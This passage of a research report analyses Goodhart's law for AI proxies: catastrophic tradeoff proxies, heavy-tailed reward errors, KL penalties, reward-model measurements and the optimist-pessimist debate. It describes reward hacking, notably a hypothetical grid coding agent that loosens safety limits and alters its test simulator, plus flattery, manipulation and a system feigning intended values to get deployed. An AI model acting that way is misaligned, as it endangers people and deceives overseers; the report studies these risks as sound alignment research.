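An invented example shows how much people can lose. Let human value be 2a + b, and let the feasible set be the quarter disc a² + b² ≤ 1 with a, b ≥ 0. Its frontier is the arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The table lists the point that maximizes each of several proxies.

| Proxy | Chosen point (a, b) | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (human value) | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.24 |
| a + b | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 |
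| a + 2b | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.79 |
| a + 10b | (0.10, 1.00) | 1.19 |
| b + a³/2 | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| b only | (0, 1) | 1.00 |

Optimizing the unweighted sum that Neth mentions loses only 5% of the best value, while swapping the weights loses 20%. As the proxy gives b more weight, human value approaches 1, and optimizing the curved proxy b + a³/2 brings it to exactly 1. That is the lowest value on the arc, so by Theorem 6.1 no tradeoff proxy is η-catastrophic for any η below 1. Although the curved proxy always prefers more of a, optimizing it leaves people with none, just as if the developers had left a out of the proxy.

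These losses have little to do with average agreement. If all points in the quarter disc are equally likely, the correlation between a + 2b and human value is only 0.66, compared with 0.99 for the spiked water valve proxy. But optimizing a + 2b without limit still achieves four-fifths of the best possible human value, while optimizing the valve proxy without limit leaves the town without water.

Developers could also do much better than the worst case if they roughly knew the exchange rate. Suppose they are sure that a matters between one and four times as much as b, when the true figure is two. Optimizing any weighted sum in that range loses at most about 5% in this example.

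### The shape of what is feasible

The same mistake can be harmless or disastrous depending on which combinations are feasible. The next table compares four regions, with human value still equal to 2a + b. The rhombus has corners at (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6), (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4).

| Feasible region | Lowest human value | Highest human value | Result of optimizing a + 2b | Result of the worst tradeoff proxy |
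|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (a and b from 0 to 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quarter disc | 0 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 1 |
| Triangle (a + b ≤ 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rhombus | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the square, the attributes don't compete, so the frontier is the single corner (1, 1), and optimizing any tradeoff proxy leads there. The railway junction works the same way. Cross and colleagues call a region "sturdy" if no tradeoff proxy is even partially catastrophic there.

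On the triangle, small errors in the weights either do no harm or do a lot of harm. Optimizing a proxy that weights a slightly more than b leads to (1, 0), the best point for people, but if the proxy weights b slightly more, the result is (0, 1), where people get half as much value.

In the rhombus, optimizing a + 2b leads to the worst feasible state, which is a total catastrophe. Corollary 6.1 shows that some suitable pair of human value function and tradeoff proxy produces a total catastrophe if and only if the region has a point from which moving to any other feasible point must raise one attribute and lower another. The corner (0, 1) is such a point. A tradeoff proxy has to agree with people only about free improvements, so that requirement doesn't restrict how it ranks this corner against the rest of the rhombus.

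Cross and colleagues describe both such regions and sturdy ones as possible but "not terribly natural". One reason to agree about the rhombus is that real systems can usually waste things. A restaurant can throw away finished meals without making anybody happier. If waste is possible at a frontier point, some feasible state is worse than that point, so optimization that ends there doesn't end in the worst feasible state. But this is little reassurance, because the point (0, 1) is worth just as little to people in the quarter disc and the triangle as in the rhombus.

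The worst case gets worse as the number of attributes grows. On the recommendation platform, optimizing a proxy that includes all four attributes could still put every resource into revenue. This would give people 10 out of a possible 20, less than the 14.1 they got from the proxy that omitted diversity and well-being. With a hundred equally important attributes and the same kind of limit, the worst proxy of this kind would leave them with a tenth of the best possible value.

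*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* suggests that each attribute could also stand for one person's values. Every tradeoff proxy would then respect unanimous preferences. But an outcome where one person gets everything and the others get nothing can still be on the Pareto frontier, since nobody else can gain unless that person loses.

### What developers would have to know

A guaranteed place on the Pareto frontier is valuable. Testing that a proxy matches human values on average can't provide this guarantee, because the proxy may still have a narrow spike at a state that is worse than another in every respect. If developers have identified the right attributes, they can also meet the condition for the guarantee by design, since any weighted sum with positive weights increases with every attribute.

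The hard part is listing all the relevant attributes and measuring them correctly. Cross and colleagues concede that their restaurant's list is incomplete. An agent that optimizes only for meals and satisfaction might fund a robbery of a richer restaurant. If the agent measures satisfaction by online reviews, fake reviews raise its rating without pleasing any customers. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* has a separate category for proxies that capture the right concept with the wrong measure, and Theorem 6.1 doesn't cover them.

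Developers would also need to know the feasible set, which may grow as the system becomes more capable. Suppose a system restricted to the quarter disc discovers a way to raise b to 1.1 by pushing a down to −5. This new state is worth −8.9 to people. It is still on the frontier, because no other state has as much b. Some proxy that values both a and b will rank it above every other state.

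## How the distribution of errors decides whether optimization helps or harms

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist by placing the errors where they do the most damage. A real proxy's errors may instead make some options look better and others worse, regardless of quality. Kwa and colleagues study the effect of optimizing such a proxy. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where the true value V and the error X are both random quantities.

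An option can get a very high score because it is very good, because the proxy greatly overrates it, or both. Its expected true value depends on which explanation is likelier, and that depends mainly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its average. Human height has a light tail because nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, while wealth has a heavy tail because some people own many thousands of times the average. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 random draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with 10,000 from a heavy-tailed one. The normal draws covered a range of less than 10, while the heavy-tailed draws included values around 400.

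A random variable X has a *heavy tail* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0. Power-law distributions, such as one where this probability falls like 1/x³, have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

A proxy score is the sum of two independent quantities, the true value and the error, and their tails affect how the score becomes large. If both are normal with the same spread, an unusually high score probably comes from both being fairly large, whereas if they are heavy-tailed, one is probably enormous and the other ordinary.

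### Two errors with the same spread

Suppose first that V and X are independent and that both are normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option with score s and value v must have an error of s − v, so the probability density of v, given the score, is proportional to

e^(−v²/2) · e^(−(s−v)²/2) = e^(−s²/4) · e^(−(v−s/2)²).

For a given score s, the true value follows a bell curve centred on s/2, so the expected true value is half the score and keeps rising as the score rises. If the error varies more than the value does, the expected true value is a smaller fraction of the score, but that fraction is always positive.

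If the error instead has a heavy-tailed distribution with the same average and standard deviation, and a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², the correlation between proxy and value is still 0.71.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
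| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

The heavy-tailed proxy is the better of the two up to a score of 3. Above that, its expected true value falls back towards 0, the average over all options.

An average option needs an error of 10 to score 10, while an option worth one unit more needs an error of only 9. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as one of 10, which easily makes up for better options being rarer. If errors are heavy-tailed, it is only 1.5 times as likely. At a score of 100, the heavy-tailed ratio, now between errors of 99 and 100, is 1.04, so the score carries almost no information about the option's value.

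Selecting for a high score also selects for error, an effect Manheim and Garrabrant call *regressional Goodhart*. It happens in both columns, but it eventually cancels the whole benefit of selection only in the second.

### When true value has a maximum

If the best possible option is worth 1, expected value can't rise forever. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out where it ends up. They study *best-of-N* selection, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimization. If the error is independent of the value, there are three cases, depending on how much less likely a very large error is than an error one unit smaller.

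| Error | Effect of one more unit on a very large error's likelihood | Expected value at extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Falls by an ever larger factor | Approaches the maximum |
| Exponential tail | Falls by a constant factor | Levels off between the average and the maximum |
| Power law | Hardly falls at all | Returns to the average |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse an example of the middle case in which values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and errors are exponentially distributed. If the average error is 0.1, expected value reaches 0.90 and stays there however high the score gets.

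### A penalty for departing from the base model

The penalty in RLHF, β times the KL divergence from the base model, is supposed to keep errors under control. Kwa and colleagues' first theorem shows why this may fail. If rewards have a heavy tail under the original distribution, a new distribution can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the original arbitrarily small.

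The proof picks a large reward t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is then roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / Pr(reward > t)].

With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, one in 100,000 of the model's answers has a reward above a million. The penalty for this depends on how rare such answers were under the base model.

| Original chance of a reward above t | KL divergence of the new distribution |
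|---|---|
| 1/t³ (power law) | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (exponential) | 10 |
| Normal tail | 5 million |

With a power law, the model gains 10 points of average reward with almost no KL divergence, and 99,999 out of 100,000 answers stay essentially the same. Raising t reduces the divergence further. The second theorem shows that this can't happen with light-tailed rewards, because limiting the divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain disappears as the divergence goes to zero.

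The third theorem applies the first to language models. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to some way of choosing tokens. If true value is light-tailed but the errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a vanishing KL divergence, while their true value approaches a level no higher than the base model's. So a small KL divergence doesn't rule out catastrophic Goodhart.

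Their fourth theorem shows that weakening the penalty raises expected true value without limit if value V and error X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. This follows from the Boltzmann formula. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Since X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't change how V is distributed. Expected true value is therefore the same as if the system had optimized V itself with the same β, although the KL divergence is larger. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite and the formula has no solution.

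Two more theorems cover a system that picks at random among all options scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the chosen option approaches the average over all options if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the value's. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. Both theorems again require the error and the value to be independent.

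The theorems about the penalty show that bad policies with high rewards exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, in which case true value might grow too. They worry more about holding the KL divergence at a fixed level, as some developers do. A model that already exploits errors can then gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

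### Weak, strong and benign effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider the top fraction α of options by proxy score and ask whether the proxy still correlates with the true goal among them. They call the Goodhart effect *weak* if the correlation has dropped to about zero, because further optimization is useless, and *strong* if it is negative, because further optimization does harm.

How strictly one can select by a proxy before it stops being informative depends greatly on the tails of the distributions. With normal distributions and an overall correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula suggests that the proxy stays informative until selection reaches roughly the top one in 50 billion. If the goal is instead evenly spread and the error follows a power law, the formula puts the limit at about the top 14%. With those same distributions, a correlation of 0.9 moves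 the limit to the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough because they come from an approximation for small errors. When the goal also follows a power law, the proxy stays informative under much stricter selection, and if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, it stays informative however strict the selection.

The correlation turns negative because, under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it is likely to overshoot. Suppose the error's density falls like 1/x⁴ and we select all options that score at least 10. Among those worth 1, the average score is 14.5. Those worth 0 need a larger error to reach 10, and they average 15. So within the selected group, higher scores go with lower value. This harm is relative to stopping earlier, since expected value falls back to the average of all options but not below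 it.

Zero correlation doesn't always mean that optimization does harm, either. In the normal case above, the correlation between score and value among the top options slowly goes to zero, even though expected value is always half the score. This happens because the selected options have similar scores, so the differences between them are mostly error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case *benign* and defines the strong effect more strictly, as a fall in the goal's expected value to its minimum.

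### When errors depend on value

Independence means that the proxy is as likely to overrate a terrible answer by a given amount as an excellent one. This assumption simplifies proofs but is hard to believe. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update both raised the model's ratings and made its answers bad, so the error and the harm had the same cause. Similarly, a reviewer may judge ordinary research plans fairly well but give a high rating to a plan designed to manipulate them, because the manipulation that makes the plan bad also raises its rating.

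Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *extremal Goodhart* for cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values. Regressional Goodhart needs only noise, and when that noise is independent, strict selection never leaves people worse off than a random choice would, but under extremal Goodhart it can. The catastrophic proxies of Cross and colleagues are extreme examples, since they are accurate almost everywhere but wrong at their highest values.

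Even light-tailed errors can make optimization harmful if their distribution depends on true value. Suppose half of all options are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth 0. All errors are normal and average zero, but their standard deviation is 1 for good options and 2 for bad ones. Among options that score 2 on the proxy, two-thirds are good. At a score of 3, fewer than half are, and at 5, only 1.5%. Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors. If the errors' spread depends on true value and is largest at one particular value, selecting for ever higher scores leads to options with that value. If the spread is largest for bad answers, best-of-N selection eventually does worse than random choice. In one of their simulations where more selection did harm, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

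El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. Their options are worth zero or less, and very bad ones are exponentially rare. At every level of value, the errors average zero and have the same variance, so a developer who checked both would find nothing wrong. But the error distribution has a slightly heavier tail for worse options. For the best options, the density of large errors falls as the inverse fifth power of their size, and the exponent approaches four as options get worse. This small difference makes the expected value of the selected option fall without limit as selection gets stricter.

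Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to study dependence more systematically, and analyse two cases. In the first, value and error jointly follow a normal distribution. If value varies more than error, they show that expected value at a high threshold m is about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the value, b that of the error and c their covariance. It keeps rising with m, so the effect is benign. The sign depends on a + c, which is the covariance between the proxy and the value. In a jointly normal world, then, any proxy with a positive correlation to human value remains useful under unlimited optimization.

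The second case combines a light-tailed value with a power-law error, built so that options of low value tend to have large errors. The average value is 1 and the minimum is 0. As optimization continues, expected value falls to 0, whereas it would return to 1 if value and error were independent. The fall is faster when the error's tail is lighter. For example, options with errors more than ten times the smallest possible error are worth 0.01 on average if such errors have a 1% chance of occurring, and 0.0001 if they have a 0.01% chance. This single constructed example shows that optimization can do active harm when value and error are dependent, but not how common such harm is.

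Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize the first case by saying that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. That holds for joint normality but not in general, as the example with good and bad options shows. Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample, in which value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. Excellent options then have no errors to raise their scores, so mediocre ones fill the top of the ranking. Kwa and colleagues say that expected value approaches 0 as optimization increases. It actually approaches 1, because the best of the mediocre options need the smallest errors to reach the top, but the counterexample still works. If every option had the larger errors, expected value would rise without limit, so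 making the proxy more accurate for the best options makes optimization worse.

The system's own effects can also create dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system whose users come to like whatever they have been shown. Their measure of user satisfaction treats tastes as more stable than they are. Across 100,000 candidate systems, this measure has a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The best candidate achieves a true satisfaction of 56,539, while the one the measure ranks highest achieves 986.

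### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models that were fairly small for 2024, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores on the chatbot's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

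Since random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate as highly as possible. The best ones were so unlikely under the chatbot that using one in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13, while raising average reward by only about 0.02. Their first theorem describes the opposite case, in which reward rises a lot with little KL divergence. But they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

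*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes Kwa and colleagues as concluding that current reward models are light-tailed in practice. They tested only two models, which is a narrow basis for that conclusion, and they measured the tail of the scores and inferred the tail of the errors from it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. They also cite an attack that searches directly for token patterns and finds nonsensical text with abnormally high rewards.

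How heavy the tail is also depends on the scale used for the scores. Zhang and colleagues raised a reward model's scores to powers of up to ten while keeping their signs, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but gives the scores a heavy tail. When they trained on these scores with a KL penalty, answer quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, first rose and then collapsed. Best-of-N selection would have chosen the same answers with the original scores as with the transformed ones, because it uses only their ranking.

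Checking whether the highest-scoring answers are actually good is more informative. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the highest score among a model's correct answers with the highest score among its incorrect ones. If a share p of the model's answers is correct, n attempts give about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. The selected answer is correct only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one.

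Gui and colleagues ran such a check in October 2026, using public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth by score were at least as good as the average answer. The other six combinations were all in code generation. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, the best-scoring of two answers was better than a random one, but the best-scoring of 32 was correct 5.9 percentage points less often than the best-scoring of two. With three other models, selecting by score lowered accuracy from the start. One of these was Starling-7B, apparently the model whose scores had looked normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues. Selecting the highest-scoring of 32 answers with it lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with a random choice.

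The shape of the score distribution did not help predict such failures. On a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, the spread of the top scores got 0.36. Ordinary ranking accuracy got 0.97, almost the same as the 0.98 for directly checking the top-scored answers. This suggests that an average measure can warn of problems among the top-scored answers, at least at this level of optimization.

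Choosing among 32 answers is weak optimization, though. Gui and colleagues show that if a proxy is flawed only in the top fraction δ of its scores, the flaw can change the result of best-of-N by at most Nδ times the range of true value. If the flaw affects the top 0.01%, it can change the result of best-of-32 by at most about 0.3% of that range. But the best of 100,000 answers would almost always come from the flawed part.

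### Is harm the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, infer from these theorems that the strong Goodhart effect is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization. Their argument has four steps:

1. What a trained system does always differs somewhat from what its developers intended, because developers can't specify their intentions exactly and training is imperfect.
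2. To avoid the strong effect, this discrepancy must have a thinner tail than the true goal.
3. That is unlikely for complex human preferences, since the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.
4. Developers can't measure the tail without an exact description of the goal, so they can't find out in advance where optimization starts to do harm. They should therefore limit it on principle.

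The first step is hard to dispute, but the second goes further than the theorems support. If value and error are independent and normally distributed, expected value still rises with the score even when the error's standard deviation is ten times the value's, though only at about 1% of the score's rate. If the error is exponential and the value has a maximum, the error has the thicker tail, yet expected value levels off without falling. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions.

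The third step is the least secure. Many unconstrained dimensions don't by themselves produce a heavy tail. If the discrepancy is the sum of many small independent errors, adding more errors brings its distribution closer to normal. The argument works only if errors can become enormous in a few dimensions, or if error and value are dependent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would support the argument better, because in that model every attribute the proxy omits loses resources to those it includes. But dependence can also make optimization more helpful. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, when errors varied most for the best answers, selection kept improving the result up to the largest N they tried.

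The measurements on reward models don't settle whether optimization helps or harms here, because they concern single answers. Maier and colleagues' argument concerns entire trained models, which training selects by their score on the training objective. Nobody has measured the tail of the error distribution across such models, and Maier and colleagues say nobody can. This ignorance is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the harmful case is the usual one. Their recommendation doesn't require it to be, because if going too far could cause an irreversible loss of control, as they expect, even a modest chance of the harmful case could justify a limit on optimization.

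## How likely a catastrophic proxy is

An existence theorem needs only one bad example. Cross and colleagues construct theirs by adding a spike at the state people like least, which no developer trains a system to do. The main objection to their theorems is therefore that training may never produce such a proxy, and they largely accept this. When the proxy condition is strong, they write, "we expect the most natural proxies will be well-aligned with humanity". Their model doesn't include a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce, so they can't say how often a catastrophic one would occur.

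The probability depends heavily on that distribution. In the railway with 30 switches, suppose the best setting is worth 0.99 and 1% of settings cause the worst crash. Suppose also that training leaves one error, which gives a random setting a random rating between 0 and 1. The proxy is catastrophic only if that setting causes a crash (a 1% chance) and its rating exceeds 0.99 (another 1%), which happens to one proxy in 10,000. With 1,073 errors, the most that a tolerance of one in a million allows, one of them almost certainly gets the top rating. It still belongs to a random setting, so about 1% of these proxies are catastrophic. The others lead to an ordinary setting instead of the best one.

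If errors occur at random, unlimited optimization ends in a more or less random state, and the damage depends on how bad random states are. On a railway where 99% of settings caused the worst crash, 99% of the proxies with 1,073 errors would be catastrophic. But real errors aren't random, and much of the disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is concerns where they occur.

### The case that learned values are close enough

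*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that a proxy's errors mostly fall where they do little harm. Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, first raised this doubt in 2019. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples of how fragile human values are all remove a whole component, such as boredom. One could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom. But neural networks that learn faces from photographs don't make that kind of mistake. Grace looked at a website of generated faces and found almost none that were obviously misshapen, although she did once see one made of neon green goo. She guesses that writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people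 kept believing values were fragile after the methods changed.

She also finds it hard to describe a slight error that would be a disaster. After a lot of training, a system might have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. It isn't obvious why either error would ruin the future.

A small calculation supports her. Suppose that comfort in a room depends on a heating dial that runs from 0 to 1. Comfort is 1 at the halfway mark and falls to 0 at both ends:

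f(x) = 1 − 4(x − ½)²

The proxy g(x) = f(x) + 0.4(x − ½) favours warmth too much. It is off by 0.1 on average and by 0.2 at the ends of the dial, but its peak is at 0.55, where comfort is still 0.99. Halving the error would cut the loss to a quarter, because the loss near a smooth peak grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. The spiked proxy for the water valve had a mean error one-twentieth as large, yet optimizing it left the town without water. If training errors usually resemble the tilt on the dial, average agreement is much more reassuring than the theorems suggest.

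Grace also argues that human values are a region, not a single point. People disagree even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future run by an AI system with values inside this region would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by some other human. A larger region around it contains values that laws and incentives can keep in check, as they do with most people who have bad intentions. Grace expects this outer region to be smaller for more capable systems. The question for her is whether developers can get a system's values close enough to human ones, and nobody knows how close they need to be.

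In 2019 she gave even more weight to time. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can keep modifying them, a moderate error matters less than how quickly people correct it. Companies and political processes already pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and societies have ways of restraining them. This view drops the assumption that developers align a system once and then let it optimize without limit.

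### A typical face and the highest-scoring face

The most serious reply is that face generators produce typical faces, whereas an optimizer looks for the state with the highest rating. Grace's critics say that the right comparison is with the picture that a face-recognition network scores highest. When researchers adjust an image to make a network respond as strongly as possible, without also keeping the image realistic, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. One goo face in ten thousand is a negligible flaw if a program draws faces at random, but a thorough search will return that face every time if it has the highest score.

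The heating dial example has the same limitation. Its proxy is harmless because the system can only turn the dial. Suppose a more capable system discovers that it can also reprogram the thermometer. The proxy's good fit across the dial's settings is no evidence about the score it gives a room with a false reading, and the search will reach that outcome if the score is high enough.

Grace's defenders answer that modern image generators don't maximize a "face score", and that even a face generator's most central output is an ordinary face. This is correct, and it suggests that a system could use what it has learned about good plans to produce more plans of the same kind. But such a system doesn't optimize its proxy without limit, so the defence doesn't show that maximizing a learned score would be safe.

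Marklund and colleagues explain why developers may not be content with that. They distinguish objectives that judge a system's actions, for example by comparing them with what a person would do, from *consequentialist* objectives, which judge only the outcome. With a consequentialist objective, a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A system can't learn the cure by imitation, because nobody can demonstrate it. But Grace thinks that if thorough optimizers cause unwelcome side effects, customers will often prefer systems that get most of the result without looking for strange new routes to it. She adds that customers may still choose more optimization than is good for other people, who bear some of the harm.

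Her argument from human disagreement has a similar difficulty. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most ordinary decisions. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* observes that if both views were taken to the extreme, classical utilitarians would seek bliss and negative utilitarians would seek nothingness. So the fact that people's values differ without disaster today doesn't show that differences of that size are safe under strong optimization. Grace fairly answers that anyone who believes this should worry about powerful humans too, but that broadens the problem without making it less serious.

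She thinks the errors are probably small, provided developers avoid training a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values in order to be deployed. Such a system's good behaviour in training would not be evidence that its values are close to the intended ones, and they could be almost anything.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts, because they want different things from an answer. Grace is predicting what will probably happen. Some of her critics want the assurance an engineer wants before building the world's longest bridge, which is a calculation showing that it will stand and not just a record of earlier bridges that did. The existence theorems are a serious obstacle to that kind of assurance but only weak evidence against Grace's prediction.

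### A probability from simplicity

One could try to estimate the chance of catastrophe by assigning each proxy a probability. Cross and colleagues consider a *simplicity prior*, which favours functions that a short computer program can produce, because there is evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions. A function's prior probability is the chance that a program outputs it when coin tosses decide the program's bits, so a function with a 20-bit program gets at least about one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is the total probability of the catastrophic proxies that pass the test, divided by the total for all proxies that pass.

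But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The prior therefore requires a choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. As Cross and colleagues note, this choice can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one likes. A proof from August 2026 applies this to catastrophe, and a version of it with ten bits goes as follows:

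1. Take any universal machine, and any catastrophic proxy g that passes the test.
2. Build a new machine that reads a program one bit at a time. If it finds a 1 among the first ten bits, it stops and outputs g.
3. If the first ten bits are all 0, the new machine hands the rest of the program to the old one. It can therefore still run everything the old machine could, so it is universal as well.
4. A random program has a 1 among its first ten bits with a probability of 1,023/1,024. The chance of catastrophe is at least that high.

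If the new machine outputs f instead of g, then by the same steps the chance of catastrophe is at most 1/1,024. Reserving more than ten bits can bring the chance as close as one likes to 1 with g, or to 0 with f.

Neither machine is a realistic model of training, since each has the answer built in. The proof shows only that a preference for simplicity doesn't settle the question by itself. Theorists often ignore the choice of machine because it changes the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for very long programs. But it matters a great deal here, because each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a few dozen bits can separate a remote risk from a near certainty. A useful estimate would need a machine whose measure of simplicity matches that of a real training process, and researchers have yet to identify one.

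An ordinary programming language is less contrived, but it doesn't clearly support the optimist's view. A program for "f, except that the worst state gets a 1" is only slightly longer than a program for f. If the exception takes 20 more bits, this proxy is about a millionth as likely as an exact copy of f. The exception doesn't get longer in a larger world, because the program can find the worst state without listing its coordinates.

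It is also doubtful that a learned value function would be simple. All of the training data affects it, and there may be so much data that the function is about as complex as the data. It would be unwise for anyone worried about catastrophe to assume otherwise. But the prior still matters, however much data there is. If f and a spiked copy of it agree on every training example, both fit the data equally well, so the odds between them are still those given by the prior.

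### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how well any proxy can do when it contains only limited information about what people want, so they don't have to choose a prior over proxies. Their result describes average performance, which an existence theorem can't do. They still need probabilities for what people might want and for how the world might work.

In their model, developers fix the proxy first. The system then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Performance is the human value this achieves, averaged over possible preferences and environments. It counts as safe if it reaches the threshold V†, which lies between the primordial value (skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal) and the contemporary value (useless but harmless behaviour). Theorem 1 states that a safe proxy must satisfy

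I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

- I is the *mutual information* between human values and the proxy, in bits. It can't exceed the size of the message from which developers construct the proxy. A yes-or-no answer from a person adds at most one bit.
- p is the *attainability*. For each outcome, take the best chance that a fully informed system has of bringing it about, and average this over the possible environments. The theorem uses the highest such average for any outcome.
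- V̄ is the primordial value, which is an average, and σ̄ is the corresponding standard deviation.
- D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, D(a ‖ b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

D is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is needed because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank backups highly too, for a total of about 1/p safe outcomes.

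The paper illustrates this with a simple case, to which this report adds numbers. The case has an endless list of outcomes. Each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and worth 1, and is otherwise worth 0. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The case also has an endless list of policies, 95% of them safe. The first safe policy leads to the first attainable safe outcome, the second to the second, and so on. (Safe policies can be common while safe outcomes are rare only because both lists are endless.) The safety threshold is 0.9. The minimum then follows in four steps.

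1. *Sort the outcomes into a million groups at random and draw one group.* Only the outcomes in that group are attainable, which gives each outcome its one-in-a-million chance.
2. *Find the top-rated outcome in each group.* The system will choose the one in the group drawn. Since the developers fixed the proxy before the draw, these million outcomes must be safe 90% of the time on average.
3. *Count the bits for one group.* Without any information, the top-rated outcome is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 90% takes at least D(0.9 ‖ 0.01), or about 5.5 bits.
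4. *Add up the groups.* Values are independent, so information about one group is no help with another. A million groups need at least 5.5 million bits. Doing better in some groups and worse in others saves nothing.

The same argument limits what a proxy with less information can achieve.

| Information about human values | Highest possible chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 100,000 bits | 7% |
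| 1 million bits | 28% |
| 3 million bits | 60% |
| 5.5 million bits | 90% |

A policy chosen at random would be safe 95% of the time. In this world, a perfect optimizer with a million bits about human values does far worse than a system that knows nothing. (The general theorem has to allow for negative rewards and gives a lower minimum here, 3.2 million bits.)

Still, 5.5 million bits is only about 700 kilobytes, roughly a long novel stored as plain text. Collecting that much through yes-or-no questions would take at least 5.5 million answers, which is a lot of work but possible. If the attainability were one in a billion, it would take at least 5.5 billion. So the amount of data the theorem requires can range from modest to hopelessly large, depending on the numbers used.

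### The coding agent

Marklund and colleagues argue that avoiding a catastrophic proxy is nearly hopeless, using their example of a coding agent for the electricity grid. Suppose its proxy now rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. The agent scores very well on the proxy while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Developers could patch the proxy against this trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance.

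An outcome in this example is a complete record of the agent's future, including prompts, data and test logs. The paper suggests that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan might need to include millions or billions of them, and nobody can supply millions of terabytes of information about human preferences.

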